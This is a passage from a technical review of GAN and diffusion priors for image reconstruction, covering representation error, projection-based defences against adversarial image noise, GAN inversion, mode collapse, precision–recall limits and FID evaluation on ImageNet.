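|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 0.009 (100 measurements) |
| CelebA | 0.020 | 0.028 (500 measurements) |

Representation error accounts for more than half of the total for digits and about 70% for faces. The two rows use different pixel scales (0 to 1 for MNIST, −1 to 1 for CelebA), but the typical error with the whole image visible is about 7% of the full scale in both. These shares assume that the search does as well on real images as on generated ones, which is harder to verify. If real images are harder to fit, as they may well be, part of the 0.020 is optimisation error. Still, the plateau is what one would expect if the generator's range does not contain the image.

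Later researchers extended the approach to many other problems. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) lists work on removing an unknown blur, seismic imaging and recovery from one-bit measurements, along with several analyses of when the optimisation succeeds. Failures can be hard to notice, however, because a highly realistic generator can return a plausible picture that is wrong, as *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) warns.

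### Random noise and chosen noise

If the generator is linear, we can calculate exactly how much projection reduces the noise. Let G(z) = Wz, where the k columns of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The range is then a k-dimensional subspace, and its closest point to x is Px, where P = WWᵀ.

When random noise v, equally strong in all n directions, is added to an image x*, the projection keeps only the part of v that lies in k of those directions. On average, this part has k/n of the squared length of v. For k = 20 and n = 784, the remaining length is √(20/784), or about 16% of the original. For the CelebA generator's dimensions, it would be √(100/12,288), or about 9%.

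The projection also moves the image itself by the representation error η, at right angles to the subspace. By Pythagoras, the average squared error after projection is

η² + (k/n)·‖v‖².

A larger k makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Projection reduces the total error only if it removes more than it introduces. If η² is 0.005 per pixel, the MNIST figure, and the generator is treated as linear, projection reduces the squared error from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 from 0.01 per pixel to about 0.0053. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared error starts at 0.0025 and projection doubles it. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 adds at most 0.001, so the projected image would be further from the original than the attacked image was. The projected image could still be easier to classify, because its error would no longer be the one the attacker had designed.

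Ilyas and colleagues based their defence on a similar intuition, that adversarial noise is very high-dimensional while natural images are low-dimensional. The calculation supports this for random noise, but an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation. If v lies within the subspace, projection removes none of it, because Pv = v.

A working classifier is likely to be sensitive to directions within the generator's range. Suppose its score for a class is a·x, where a is a fixed list of weights. After projection the score becomes a·Px, which equals (Pa)·x. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift this score by up to ε‖Pa‖, compared with ε‖a‖ without projection. If a pointed in a random direction, projection would again leave the attacker with about 16% of the effect. But a classifier trained to tell a 3 from an 8 should give weight to the differences between them, and a good generator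 has to be able to produce those differences. In the extreme case, a lies entirely within the subspace and projection does not reduce the attack's effect.

With a curved range, projection can even magnify a change. On the parabola from earlier, the points (0.01, 2) and (−0.01, 2) are 0.02 apart, but their nearest points on the curve are on opposite sides, about 2.4 apart. This happens because both original points are far from the curve (about 1.3), so a large representation error can make the result unstable as well as inaccurate. Attacks are still possible when the representation error is small. Ilyas and colleagues found pairs of images in a generator's range that were close together but for which the classifier gave very different outputs.

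### Inverting richer generators

Bora and colleagues expected a more powerful generator with a longer code to make better use of additional measurements. StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for realistic faces, was a way to test this. It turns the code z into a second code w of 512 numbers, then feeds w into every layer of the image-making network. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) could not get reasonable reconstructions of real photographs by searching over either z or w. They succeeded by giving each of the 18 layers its own w. The enlarged search space, called W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions.

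Using a generator trained only on human faces, the enlarged search also gave fairly good reproductions of cats, dogs, cars and paintings. But it no longer repaired damage. When Abdal and colleagues removed the nose from a portrait, the result had no nose either, whereas a generator restricted to whole faces would have had to add one.

Even so, W+ is a thin set by the linear calculation. A 1,024 × 1,024 colour image has about 3.1 million numbers, so a flat space of 9,216 dimensions would keep only about 5% of the length of random noise. A search space can thus exclude nearly all random noise and still include images of cars. The positions of the codes do still reflect some of what distinguishes faces from other images. The codes for faces lay about 31 units from the average face, those for cats about 71 and those for paintings about 104. Images generated halfway between the codes of two objects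 that were not faces sometimes showed the outlines of a human face.

Tov and colleagues described the pattern as a trade-off. As the search moves further from the codes that StyleGAN received in training, the image matches the photograph more closely but looks less natural and gives worse results when edited. They designed an encoder that stays close to the original codes, accepting a slightly poorer match. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports the same trade-off when the number of dimensions varies.

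*Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) reconstructed images more accurately by also optimising StyleGAN's noise inputs, which control fine detail. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from about 20 decibels, a typical error of 10% of the full pixel range, to as much as 45 decibels, an error of about 0.6%. PSNR is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1.

ImageNet photographs are harder to reproduce. In *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce 1,000 validation photographs, one per class, with a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. Searching over the latent code alone often gave the wrong objects, textures or background. They thought this was because the generator covers only part of its training data, which in turn cover only part of the world's images. Their method, Deep Generative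 Prior, adjusts the generator's weights as well as the code to fit each photograph.

| What the method uses to fit the photograph | PSNR (decibels) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder's guess | 11.39 | 0.0850 |
| Search over the latent code | 15.97 | 0.0296 |
| Search starting from the encoder's guess | 16.46 | 0.0283 |
| The same, with small changes to early layers | 22.49 | 0.0069 |
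| Code and weights together (Deep Generative Prior) | 32.89 | 0.0013 |

Better generators have not closed this gap by themselves. In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) inverted ImageNet validation images at 512 × 512 pixels by searching over w, and reached an average PSNR of 13.5, against 10.8 for BigGAN. These figures are not comparable with those of Pan and colleagues, who used a different set-up. A PSNR of 13.5 means a typical error of about 21% of the full scale. The model's samples had an excellent FID of 2.41, so a generator can evidently produce convincing photographs without being able to reproduce a particular one accurately.

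Sauer and colleagues then applied a method from *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021), which finds the best w for an image, holds it fixed, and adjusts the generator's weights to match the image more closely. This reproduced ImageNet photographs almost exactly. It worked as well on pictures from outside ImageNet, which shows that the fit now depended little on what the generator had learned.

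A network like BigGAN has far more weights than one photograph has pixel values. If the weights are free to change, the generator can be made to produce almost any image, including one with adversarial noise. Giving the search more freedom to match an image therefore makes the prior exclude less. In the linear formula, freeing the weights corresponds to raising k to n, which reduces the representation error to zero but leaves all the noise.

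The remaining prior then depends on how the search proceeds. Pan and colleagues found that fitting the weights with an ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss could wipe out what the generator had learned. They instead measured distance using the internal features of BigGAN's own discriminator, and adjusted the early layers before the later ones so that the overall arrangement settled before the texture. To test this, they used the method to colour black-and-white photographs and ran a standard classifier on the results. Its accuracy was 49.1% with the pixel loss, 56.8% with the discriminator loss and 62.8% when they also adjusted the layers in order. All three versions could change the same weights, so the difference came from the loss and the order of adjustment. When they used the method to remove adversarial noise, they also stopped the search early, before it could reproduce the noise.

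A better generator still helps with restoration. *High-Resolution GAN Inversion for Degraded Images in Large Diverse Datasets* (2023) used StyleGAN-XL to fill in, colour and sharpen 1,000 ImageNet photographs and outperformed Deep Generative Prior with BigGAN on all three tasks.

### Diffusion models in image reconstruction

Diffusion models have since taken over much of this work. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) attributes the weaker performance of GANs and VAEs to their representation error. Reconstruction with a diffusion model typically alternates denoising steps with corrections that pull the current estimate towards the measurements. These corrections can move the estimate anywhere, because it does not have to lie on a thin set defined by a short code.

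The theory is less complete for diffusion models than for GANs. *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* (2025) noted that rigorous recovery guarantees were still largely missing, and derived some by relating one diffusion method to projected gradient descent. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) cites proofs that, under standard hardness assumptions, sampling images from the correct distribution given the measurements can be intractable, even when the measurements are linear and the diffusion model is easy to sample from without them. Guarantees therefore require assumptions about additional structure, such as sparsity.

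A newer form of inversion treats the whole denoising process as a generator and optimises the noise it starts from. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) reports that this can beat full diffusion methods, even with a crude three-step generator that produces poor faces by itself. But the starting noise normally has as many dimensions as the image, so the old trade-off applies. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, point out that such searches tend to fit the measurement noise and need early stopping or extra penalties. The one they tested did worse on X-ray scans than total variation, a simple untrained prior that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

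Denker and colleagues compared several diffusion and related methods on computed tomography scans of walnuts. With only 16 viewing angles, the best of them reached a PSNR of about 27.7, compared with 23.2 for total variation and 29.6 for a smaller model used as a learned penalty. Where information was missing, the smaller model produced a blur, while the diffusion methods added realistic but false structures that fitted the measurements. The blur is safer for a doctor or a scientist, who can see that the reconstruction has failed there.

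Denker and colleagues then trained the models on human organs, drawings of ellipses or celebrity faces, and tested them on scans of walnuts taken from 128 angles. Three of the four diffusion and related methods always did worse than total variation. The fourth beat it only when trained on faces. Denker and colleagues suspect that the models are closely tied to their training data because they are so large, with about 80 million parameters. A learned penalty with 10,000 parameters had a better PSNR than total variation whichever dataset they trained it on.

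## Why a GAN misses part of a varied dataset

Mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in its training data, would explain much of the representation error on ImageNet photographs. The training objective penalizes a GAN very little for leaving out a tenth of the data. The sizes of discriminators used in practice and the shape of a generator's range also make mode collapse more likely.

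### Objects that disappear from scenes

Pictures of scenes are useful for finding what a GAN leaves out, because they contain objects that can be counted. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 training pictures of the same kind of scene. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, to measure how much area each class took up. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

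Bau and colleagues also summarised the differences for each bedroom model in a single distance, which is lower when the objects match better. It was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, 85.2 for the later Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart. StyleGAN matched real bedrooms much better than the earlier models did, but it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

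These counts don't show whether the generator leaves people out or draws them so badly that the segmentation network misses them. To find out, Bau and colleagues tried to reproduce real photographs with the generator. Ordinary inversion of a 15-layer Progressive GAN failed even on images the GAN itself had generated, so they searched over the values a few layers into the network. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce a picture, the generator can't either.

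This search recovered generated images almost perfectly. On real photographs, it returned scenes with large human figures and fences missing, as if they had never been there. The bedroom model turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The search may work less well on real photographs than on generated ones, but that would not explain why the generator's own samples also contain too few people.

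Rarity does not explain the omissions either. People appear more often than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omitted people more often. Bau and colleagues left the reason an open question.

### How few images can pass a discriminator

Suppose a generator can produce only m different images, all of them realistic. A discriminator of unlimited size could learn the whole list and identify every image on it as generated. A real discriminator has a fixed number of weights, n. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that it can do little better than guess once m is moderately large. The proof has three steps:

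- Take one discriminator and draw m images at random from the true distribution. The discriminator's average output on these images will probably be close to its average over the whole distribution. The chance that the two differ by more than ε shrinks exponentially with ε²m. (Here ε is a tolerance on the discriminator's output, not a perturbation budget.)
- There are infinitely many discriminators with n weights, but a tiny change in the weights changes the output only slightly. A finite grid of discriminators can therefore stand in for all of them. The logarithm of the grid's size is about n log(n/ε).
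- The chance that any discriminator on the grid is off by more than ε is at most the size of the grid times the chance for a single one. This product is tiny once m is somewhat larger than n log(n/ε)/ε².

A single set of m images then works against every discriminator of that size. A generator that produced only those images would be within about ε of the best possible score. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, give m as roughly n log n/ε².

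Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because its number of weights limits it. The m images can also be new, so checking the generator's output for copies of training images would not reveal the problem.

The true Wasserstein distance would detect such a generator. Arora and colleagues considered a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre. A new point is almost certain to be at least 1.2 away from each of m earlier ones, unless m is exponentially large in the dimension. The Wasserstein distance between the distribution and a sample of m points from it is therefore at least 1.1. But the critic in a Wasserstein GAN is a finite network too, so it can only measure what Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance, the largest difference in average output between the two distributions that any network of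 a given size can achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this distance can be small either because the distributions are close or because the discriminators are too weak to separate them.

The bound still allows many images. For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, n log n/ε² is about 1.4 billion images, ignoring a constant the theorem does not specify, which is a thousand times the size of the ImageNet competition set. The theorem also shows only that a low-variety solution exists, and training might never reach it.

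### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang tested trained GANs for this problem. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Similarly, duplicates in a small batch of generated images suggest that the generator can produce only a limited number of different images. In their test, an automatic similarity measure picks out the 20 closest pairs in a batch, and a person checks those pairs for duplicates. As a rule of thumb, if batches of M images often contain a duplicate, the generator can produce about M² different images.

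A batch of M images contains about M²/2 pairs. If the generator has N equally likely images, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of at least one duplicate is about

1 − exp(−M²/2N).

Setting this to 50% gives N = M²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 M². The rule of thumb therefore overestimates N by about 40% when half the batches contain duplicates, but the test is too rough for this to matter much.

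| Generator and data | Batch size for a 50% chance of a duplicate | M² | N from the formula | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | about 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 | about 200,000 |
| ALI, CelebA faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 | about 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 | 180,000 | 5,000 per class |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 65,000 | 5,000 |
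| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 | 29,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 7,200 | 5,000 per class |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 5,000 per class |

ALI (Adversarially Learned Inference) trains an encoder alongside the generator. Stacked GAN takes the class as an input, so Arora and Zhang tested each class separately. For cars and frogs, Stacked GAN seems to have produced fewer distinct images than the training set contains. The duplicates they checked did not closely resemble any training image, so these GANs had not simply memorised their data.

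The formula can be checked against one more result. With batches of 640 faces, DCGAN's chance of producing a duplicate rose to 90%. The formula gives 83% if N is 115,000 and 72% if N is 160,000, so the lower estimate of N fits better.

The test has several weaknesses:

- It assumes that all images are about equally likely. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate 61% of the time, which would suggest a stock of only a few hundred images. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training.
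- A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact duplicates do not occur. The count depends on what a person regards as the same picture.
- The automatic measure can overlook duplicates. The estimates are therefore upper limits on variety, at least for a given standard of similarity.
- It needs sharp images. The closest pairs from a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10 were mostly blobs, and faces from a VAE were too blurry to judge. The test therefore could not establish whether VAEs produce more variety than GANs.
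- Arora and Zhang judged the results for faces against the obvious variety of human faces. They did not report how often batches of real CelebA photographs contain pairs that look just as similar.

They also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes, keeping everything else the same. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, then levelled off. This fits the theory, although the counts are thousands of times lower than the 1.4 billion in the example above. The theorem gives a number of images that is enough to pass a discriminator, but not the smallest such number, so fewer may be enough in practice.

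### How much variety there is to cover

The number of images needed to pass a discriminator depends on the discriminator, but the number needed to cover a dataset grows very quickly with the data's intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues illustrate this growth with a d-dimensional cube, where sampling only the corners takes 2ᵈ points. Their lowest estimates of intrinsic dimension are 7 for MNIST, which gives 128 corners, and 26 for ImageNet, which gives 67 million. Their highest estimates, 13 and 43, give 8,192 and 8.8 trillion. A set of images large enough to pass a discriminator could therefore cover MNIST well and still leave out most of ImageNet.

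Part of the difference in dimension comes from image size. When Pope and colleagues resized all the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and compared pairs of classes, two of their settings gave dimensions of 7.5 and 9.8 for MNIST and 15.4 and 19.8 for ImageNet. ImageNet's dimension was about twice MNIST's in this comparison, but more than three times MNIST's for the full datasets.

The absolute figures are much less certain. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) reports that the same nearest-neighbour method gave only 34 to 40 dimensions for artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. A new method gave 98 and 100. When a diffusion model denoises an image very close to the manifold, it moves the image almost straight back towards the manifold. The new method therefore counts the directions in which the model hardly ever moves an image, which are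 the directions along the manifold. For MNIST, it gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on the method, even for a single digit. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux applied eight estimators to the digit 1 and got values from 8 to 85. Estimates also vary with image resolution. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), an estimate based on a diffusion model was 97 for MNIST at its normal size and 30 at 12 × 12 pixels.

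Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, used the same methods on single classes from MNIST and ImageNet. With a standard calibration, they estimated intrinsic dimensions of 14 to 20 for the digits 7 and 3, and 21 to 28 for koalas and butterflies. When the calibration allowed for differences in contrast between photographs, the estimates for the digits stayed at 14 to 20, but those for the ImageNet classes rose to between 39 and 59.

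All these direct comparisons give ImageNet a higher dimension than MNIST, but the size of the gap varies. On the artificial images, the nearest-neighbour method underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension rose. If it does the same on real images, Pope and colleagues' figures may understate the gap.

The corner-counting argument also has limits. If the digit 1 has 66 dimensions, the cube would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ corners, yet GANs learn to draw convincing digits from 60,000 training images. Generators must use other regularities in the data. Pope and colleagues themselves found that dimension was not the only thing affecting how many samples a network needed.

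### A connected range and separate pieces

Even with a perfect discriminator, an ordinary generator could not reproduce data that lie in separate pieces. A generator is continuous, so a small change in the code makes a small change in the image. Gaussian codes fill the whole latent space, which is a single connected piece. A continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets, so the generator's range is also connected.

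Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, give an example in which the only real data are the numbers −2 and 2, equally often, and the code is uniform between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that produces both numbers must also produce every number in between. If its slope is at most 10, it needs a stretch of codes at least 0.4 long to cross the gap of 4. The codes span a total length of 2, so at least 20% of its samples are wrong. With a maximum slope of 100, the minimum is 2%. A generator that produces only the number 2 makes no wrong samples but misses half the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that a GAN may drop pieces of the data because this avoids the wrong samples.

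Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the set of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the generator's range. In the example, the generator with a slope of 10, which covers both numbers, has a precision of at most 80% and a recall of 100%. The generator that produces only the number 2 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

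For photographs, one has to estimate precision and recall from samples. The usual method draws a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. The estimated precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one ball. The estimated recall is the share of real images that lie inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. Distances are usually measured between a classifier's internal features. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues proved in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) that under certain conditions these estimates approach the true shares as the samples grow. High recall does not guarantee a small representation error, because the balls are large where generated images are sparse, and a real image there can count as covered without a close match.

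### How separate pieces limit precision

Tanielian and colleagues derived a limit on a GAN's precision when the data lie in separate pieces. Suppose there are two equally common pieces, at least a distance D apart, and the generator produces both equally often. Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances.

A code that gives an image in one piece must then be at least D/L away from any code that gives an image in the other. The codes in between give images that belong to neither piece. By a theorem about Gaussian distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the least wasteful arrangement uses a flat strip of width D/L through the centre of the latent space, with one piece on each side. Precision can therefore be at most

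2Φ(−D/2L),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If D/L = 1, the strip runs from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations and holds 38% of the codes, which limits precision to 62%. (The published theorem uses a slightly looser formula, which gives 64%.) The result is the same however many numbers the code contains. A generator ten times as steep, with D/L = 0.1, needs to waste only 4% of its codes.

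With M equally common pieces, the generator has to divide the latent space into M cells. Tanielian and colleagues assume that the cells have equal probability. Each needs a margin of width D/2L along its border, where the images are wrong. If the generator covers all M pieces, their proof limits precision to

M · Φ(−x − D/2L), where x = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/M).

They then simplify this to a looser but more convenient formula. For D/L = 1, the limits are:

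| Pieces covered | Limit from the isoperimetric inequality | Limit from the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 100 | 24% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 21% |

The limit falls because smaller cells have a larger share of their probability near the border. With two pieces, each cell is half the space, and much of its probability lies well away from the boundary. With 1,000 pieces, even the best-shaped cell begins about 3.1 standard deviations from the centre. Gaussian density drops so quickly there that most of the cell's probability lies close to its border, inside the margin. As M grows towards infinity, the maximum precision goes to zero.

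Experiments in two dimensions followed this pattern. A GAN's precision stopped improving at about 80% with nine clusters of points, and was close to zero with 25 clusters far apart.

M cannot be assumed to be 1,000 for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes may not match the separate pieces of the data. Images of its 120 dog breeds may well be connected, while a single class such as "bubble", photographed in very different settings, may consist of several pieces. Khayatkhoei and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed the data were disconnected and had not verified this for the major datasets. The ratio D/L is also unknown for most trained generators.

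A steep generator produces fewer bad samples, but its range still includes the images between the pieces of the data. When that range serves as a prior, a search for the closest image can settle on a code that random sampling would rarely draw.

### Rejection, mixtures and class labels

If the generator is steepest between the pieces, one can use steepness to find and discard the samples produced there. Tanielian and colleagues measured steepness by the norm of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. An exact calculation is slow for a large network, so they estimated the norm by making about ten tiny random changes to the code and measuring how much the image changed. They then rejected the samples with the highest values, which for MNIST digits included shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6.

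Another solution is to break up the generator or its input. DeliGAN, an earlier method, draws the code from a mixture of Gaussians. Khayatkhoei and colleagues used several generators, along with a network that guesses which of them made each image. They rewarded the generators when the guess was right, which encourages each one to specialise in a different piece of the data. Tanielian and colleagues compared these methods:

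| Method | MNIST precision | MNIST recall | Fashion-MNIST precision | Fashion-MNIST recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 91.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Single generator, steepest 20% rejected | 93.3% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| Mixture of Gaussians (DeliGAN) | 89.0% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Mixture of generators | 93.4% | 92.3% | 87.4% | 88.1% |

The gains in precision were at most 3.5 percentage points, and no method raised recall on either dataset. Rejecting samples cannot raise recall because it adds no missing images. The single generator's precision on MNIST was already 91.2%, far above the 37% limit for ten pieces with D/L = 1. If the ten digits were equal, separate pieces, that precision would require D/L to be about 0.1 or less, so the trained generator was probably quite steep. The ball-based estimate of precision may also be too high.

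The mixture did somewhat better in Khayatkhoei and colleagues' own experiments. They combined 20,000 faces from CelebA with 20,000 bedrooms, which surely form separate pieces. A single generator sometimes produced blends of a face and a bedroom, while the mixture of five generators did not. The mixture's FID was 7.67, compared with 8.30 for the single generator.

This worked only when the system learned how often to use each generator. If there are more generators than pieces and all have equal weight, some have to share a piece or produce images outside the data. On MNIST, a mixture of 20 equally weighted generators matched the true proportions of the digits less well than a single generator, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0023 against 0.0013. With learned weights, the divergence fell to 0.0006. These tests involved two kinds of picture or ten digits, so they are weak evidence of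 whether mixtures would work for a dataset like ImageNet.

Combining several generators and discriminators does not remove the limit set by the discriminator either. Arora and colleagues had proposed such mixtures to make training more stable. With five of each, a mixture raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN of about the same total size reached 7.34. But when Arora and Zhang ran the birthday test on faces, a mixture of three still produced duplicates in batches of about 400, as a single DCGAN did.

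Class labels are the simplest way to divide the range. A generator that also takes a label as input can have a separate connected range for each class, so it need not pass through half-bird, half-cat images. Labels don't remove the gaps within a class. Tanielian and colleagues ranked BigGAN's ImageNet samples by steepness within each class and found that many of the steepest did not look like real images. For varied classes such as "bubble" and "house finch", rejecting the steepest samples worked better than BigGAN's own method, which avoids extreme latent codes. BigGAN's method did particularly well on simpler classes such as "parachute".

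Giving a GAN class labels doesn't make its discriminator any larger. Stacked GAN took the class label as an input, and the birthday test still found duplicates in batches of only 50 generated images of cars or frogs.

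## How well GANs model ImageNet

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) report in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* that StyleGAN2 has an FID of 3.78 on portraits of 256 × 256 pixels. Sauer and colleagues report an FID of 49.20 for StyleGAN2 on ImageNet at the same size. FIDs for different datasets are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large shows that ImageNet was much harder to model.

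FFHQ is a collection of portraits whose makers aligned every face, so the eyes and mouth are always in nearly the same place. In ImageNet photographs, the object can be anywhere in the frame and at any size, and a generator has to learn all this variation for 1,000 classes. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, found that BigGAN did well on dogs, which are common in the dataset and largely a matter of texture, but much worse on crowds and unaligned human faces.

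### What FID measures

To compute the FID, one runs a set of real images and usually 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 features from near its last layer. Let μᵣ and Σᵣ be the mean and covariance matrix of these features for the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g the same for the generated ones. Then

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½ ),

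where tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this becomes (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real standard deviation is 1, a generator with the right average but half the right spread gets 0.25. FID therefore does penalise a lack of variety.

But the FID uses only means and covariances, so it can miss a great deal. Suppose a generator reproduces 999 of 1,000 equally common classes perfectly and never produces the last one. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 over the other classes, and the missing class has the same spread but a mean five standard deviations away, the omission adds only 0.00018 to the FID. Shifting that feature by 0.013 standard deviations in every generated image would add as much.

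FID also depends on the choice of features. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) passed ImageNet photographs through VQ-VAE-2, a model that compresses images and reconstructs them. The copies looked nearly identical to the originals, but their FID was 8.69, compared with 2.47 for the originals. New images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN with more layers, had an FID of 7.42, so by this measure they were closer to real photographs than the near-copies were.

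*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) lists other known problems with FID. The score depends on how many images are generated, and resizing or JPEG compression can shift it by as much as some claimed improvements. It also rates diffusion models worse than human judges do. A more basic problem for evaluating a prior is that FID describes a whole set of images, so it cannot show whether the generator can produce a close match for any particular photograph.

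### BigGAN's large batches

Brock and colleagues gave the class label to both networks, so that the generator produces images of a requested class and the discriminator estimates whether an image is a real example of that class. They raised the Inception score by 46% by increasing the batch size (the number of images in each update) from 256 to 2,048. They suggested that a larger batch covers more of the variety in the data and so gives both networks better gradients. Making the layers 50% wider raised the score by a further 21%.

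BigGAN can also trade variety for quality after training. The truncation trick redraws any number in the latent code that falls outside a chosen range. A narrow range keeps the codes close to the centre of their distribution, where the images look better but resemble each other more. Some of the large models produced artefacts when given truncated codes, so Brock and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the generator's filters dissimilar. This made more of the models usable with truncation.

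Training at this scale eventually collapsed, and image quality deteriorated suddenly. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images prevented the collapse but cut the Inception score by 45%, and even the weakest penalty that worked cut it by 20%. Brock and colleagues therefore chose to let training collapse and use a copy of the network saved beforehand.

They also found that the discriminator classified more than 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of validation images, no better than guessing, so it had evidently memorised much of the training set. Li and Malik's argument about a discriminator that recognises every training image is therefore more realistic for large GANs than for small ones.

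### Pretrained features for StyleGAN-XL

Several attempts to train StyleGAN on ImageNet had failed, and some researchers suspected that its design was too restrictive. Sauer and colleagues thought the problem was the training. They used Projected GAN, in which the discriminator receives features from a frozen, pretrained image network instead of raw pixels, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch which aspects of an image matter. If the discriminator relied on just a few of these features, it would encourage mode collapse, so the method mixes them at random to prevent this.

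Sauer and colleagues added their changes one at a time, training each version on 128 × 128 images for the equivalent of 15 days on one graphics processor:

| Version | FID | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 | 15.30 |
| + pretrained features in the discriminator, shorter latent code | 22.98 | 57.62 |
| + pretrained class vectors | 20.91 | 35.79 |
| + training on small images first, then larger ones | 19.51 | 35.74 |
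| + a second pretrained feature network | 12.43 | 56.72 |
| + guidance from a classifier during training | 12.24 | 86.21 |

The first change more than halved the FID, but recall was only 0.004 because the model produced very similar images within each class, which the Inception score does not penalise. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the class vectors had collapsed during training, so they initialised each vector with the average of pretrained features for its class. Recall rose to 0.15, but the Inception score fell. They had also shortened the latent code from 512 numbers to 64, citing Pope and colleagues' estimate that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension of about 40.

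The finished model, StyleGAN-XL, reached an FID of 2.30 at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep. Its recall was 0.53, almost twice BigGAN-deep's 0.28, but its precision was lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.87.

Training with pretrained features could lower a GAN's FID without improving its images, because Inception is itself an ImageNet classifier and may respond to the same features. To check, Sauer and colleagues also computed the distance using an Inception network with random weights. StyleGAN-XL scored 7.06 and BigGAN-deep 75.24, so similar features don't fully explain the large improvement over BigGAN-deep.

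### A simpler loss and transformer GANs

An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately, so a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and generated. R3GAN, by Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, instead uses an existing "relativistic" loss, which depends on the difference D(G(z)) − D(x) between the scores of a generated image and a real one. Comparing generated images with individual real ones in effect puts a boundary near each real image. According to earlier theory, this loss has no local minima in which the generator omits part of the data, although gradient descent may still fail to reach the best solution.

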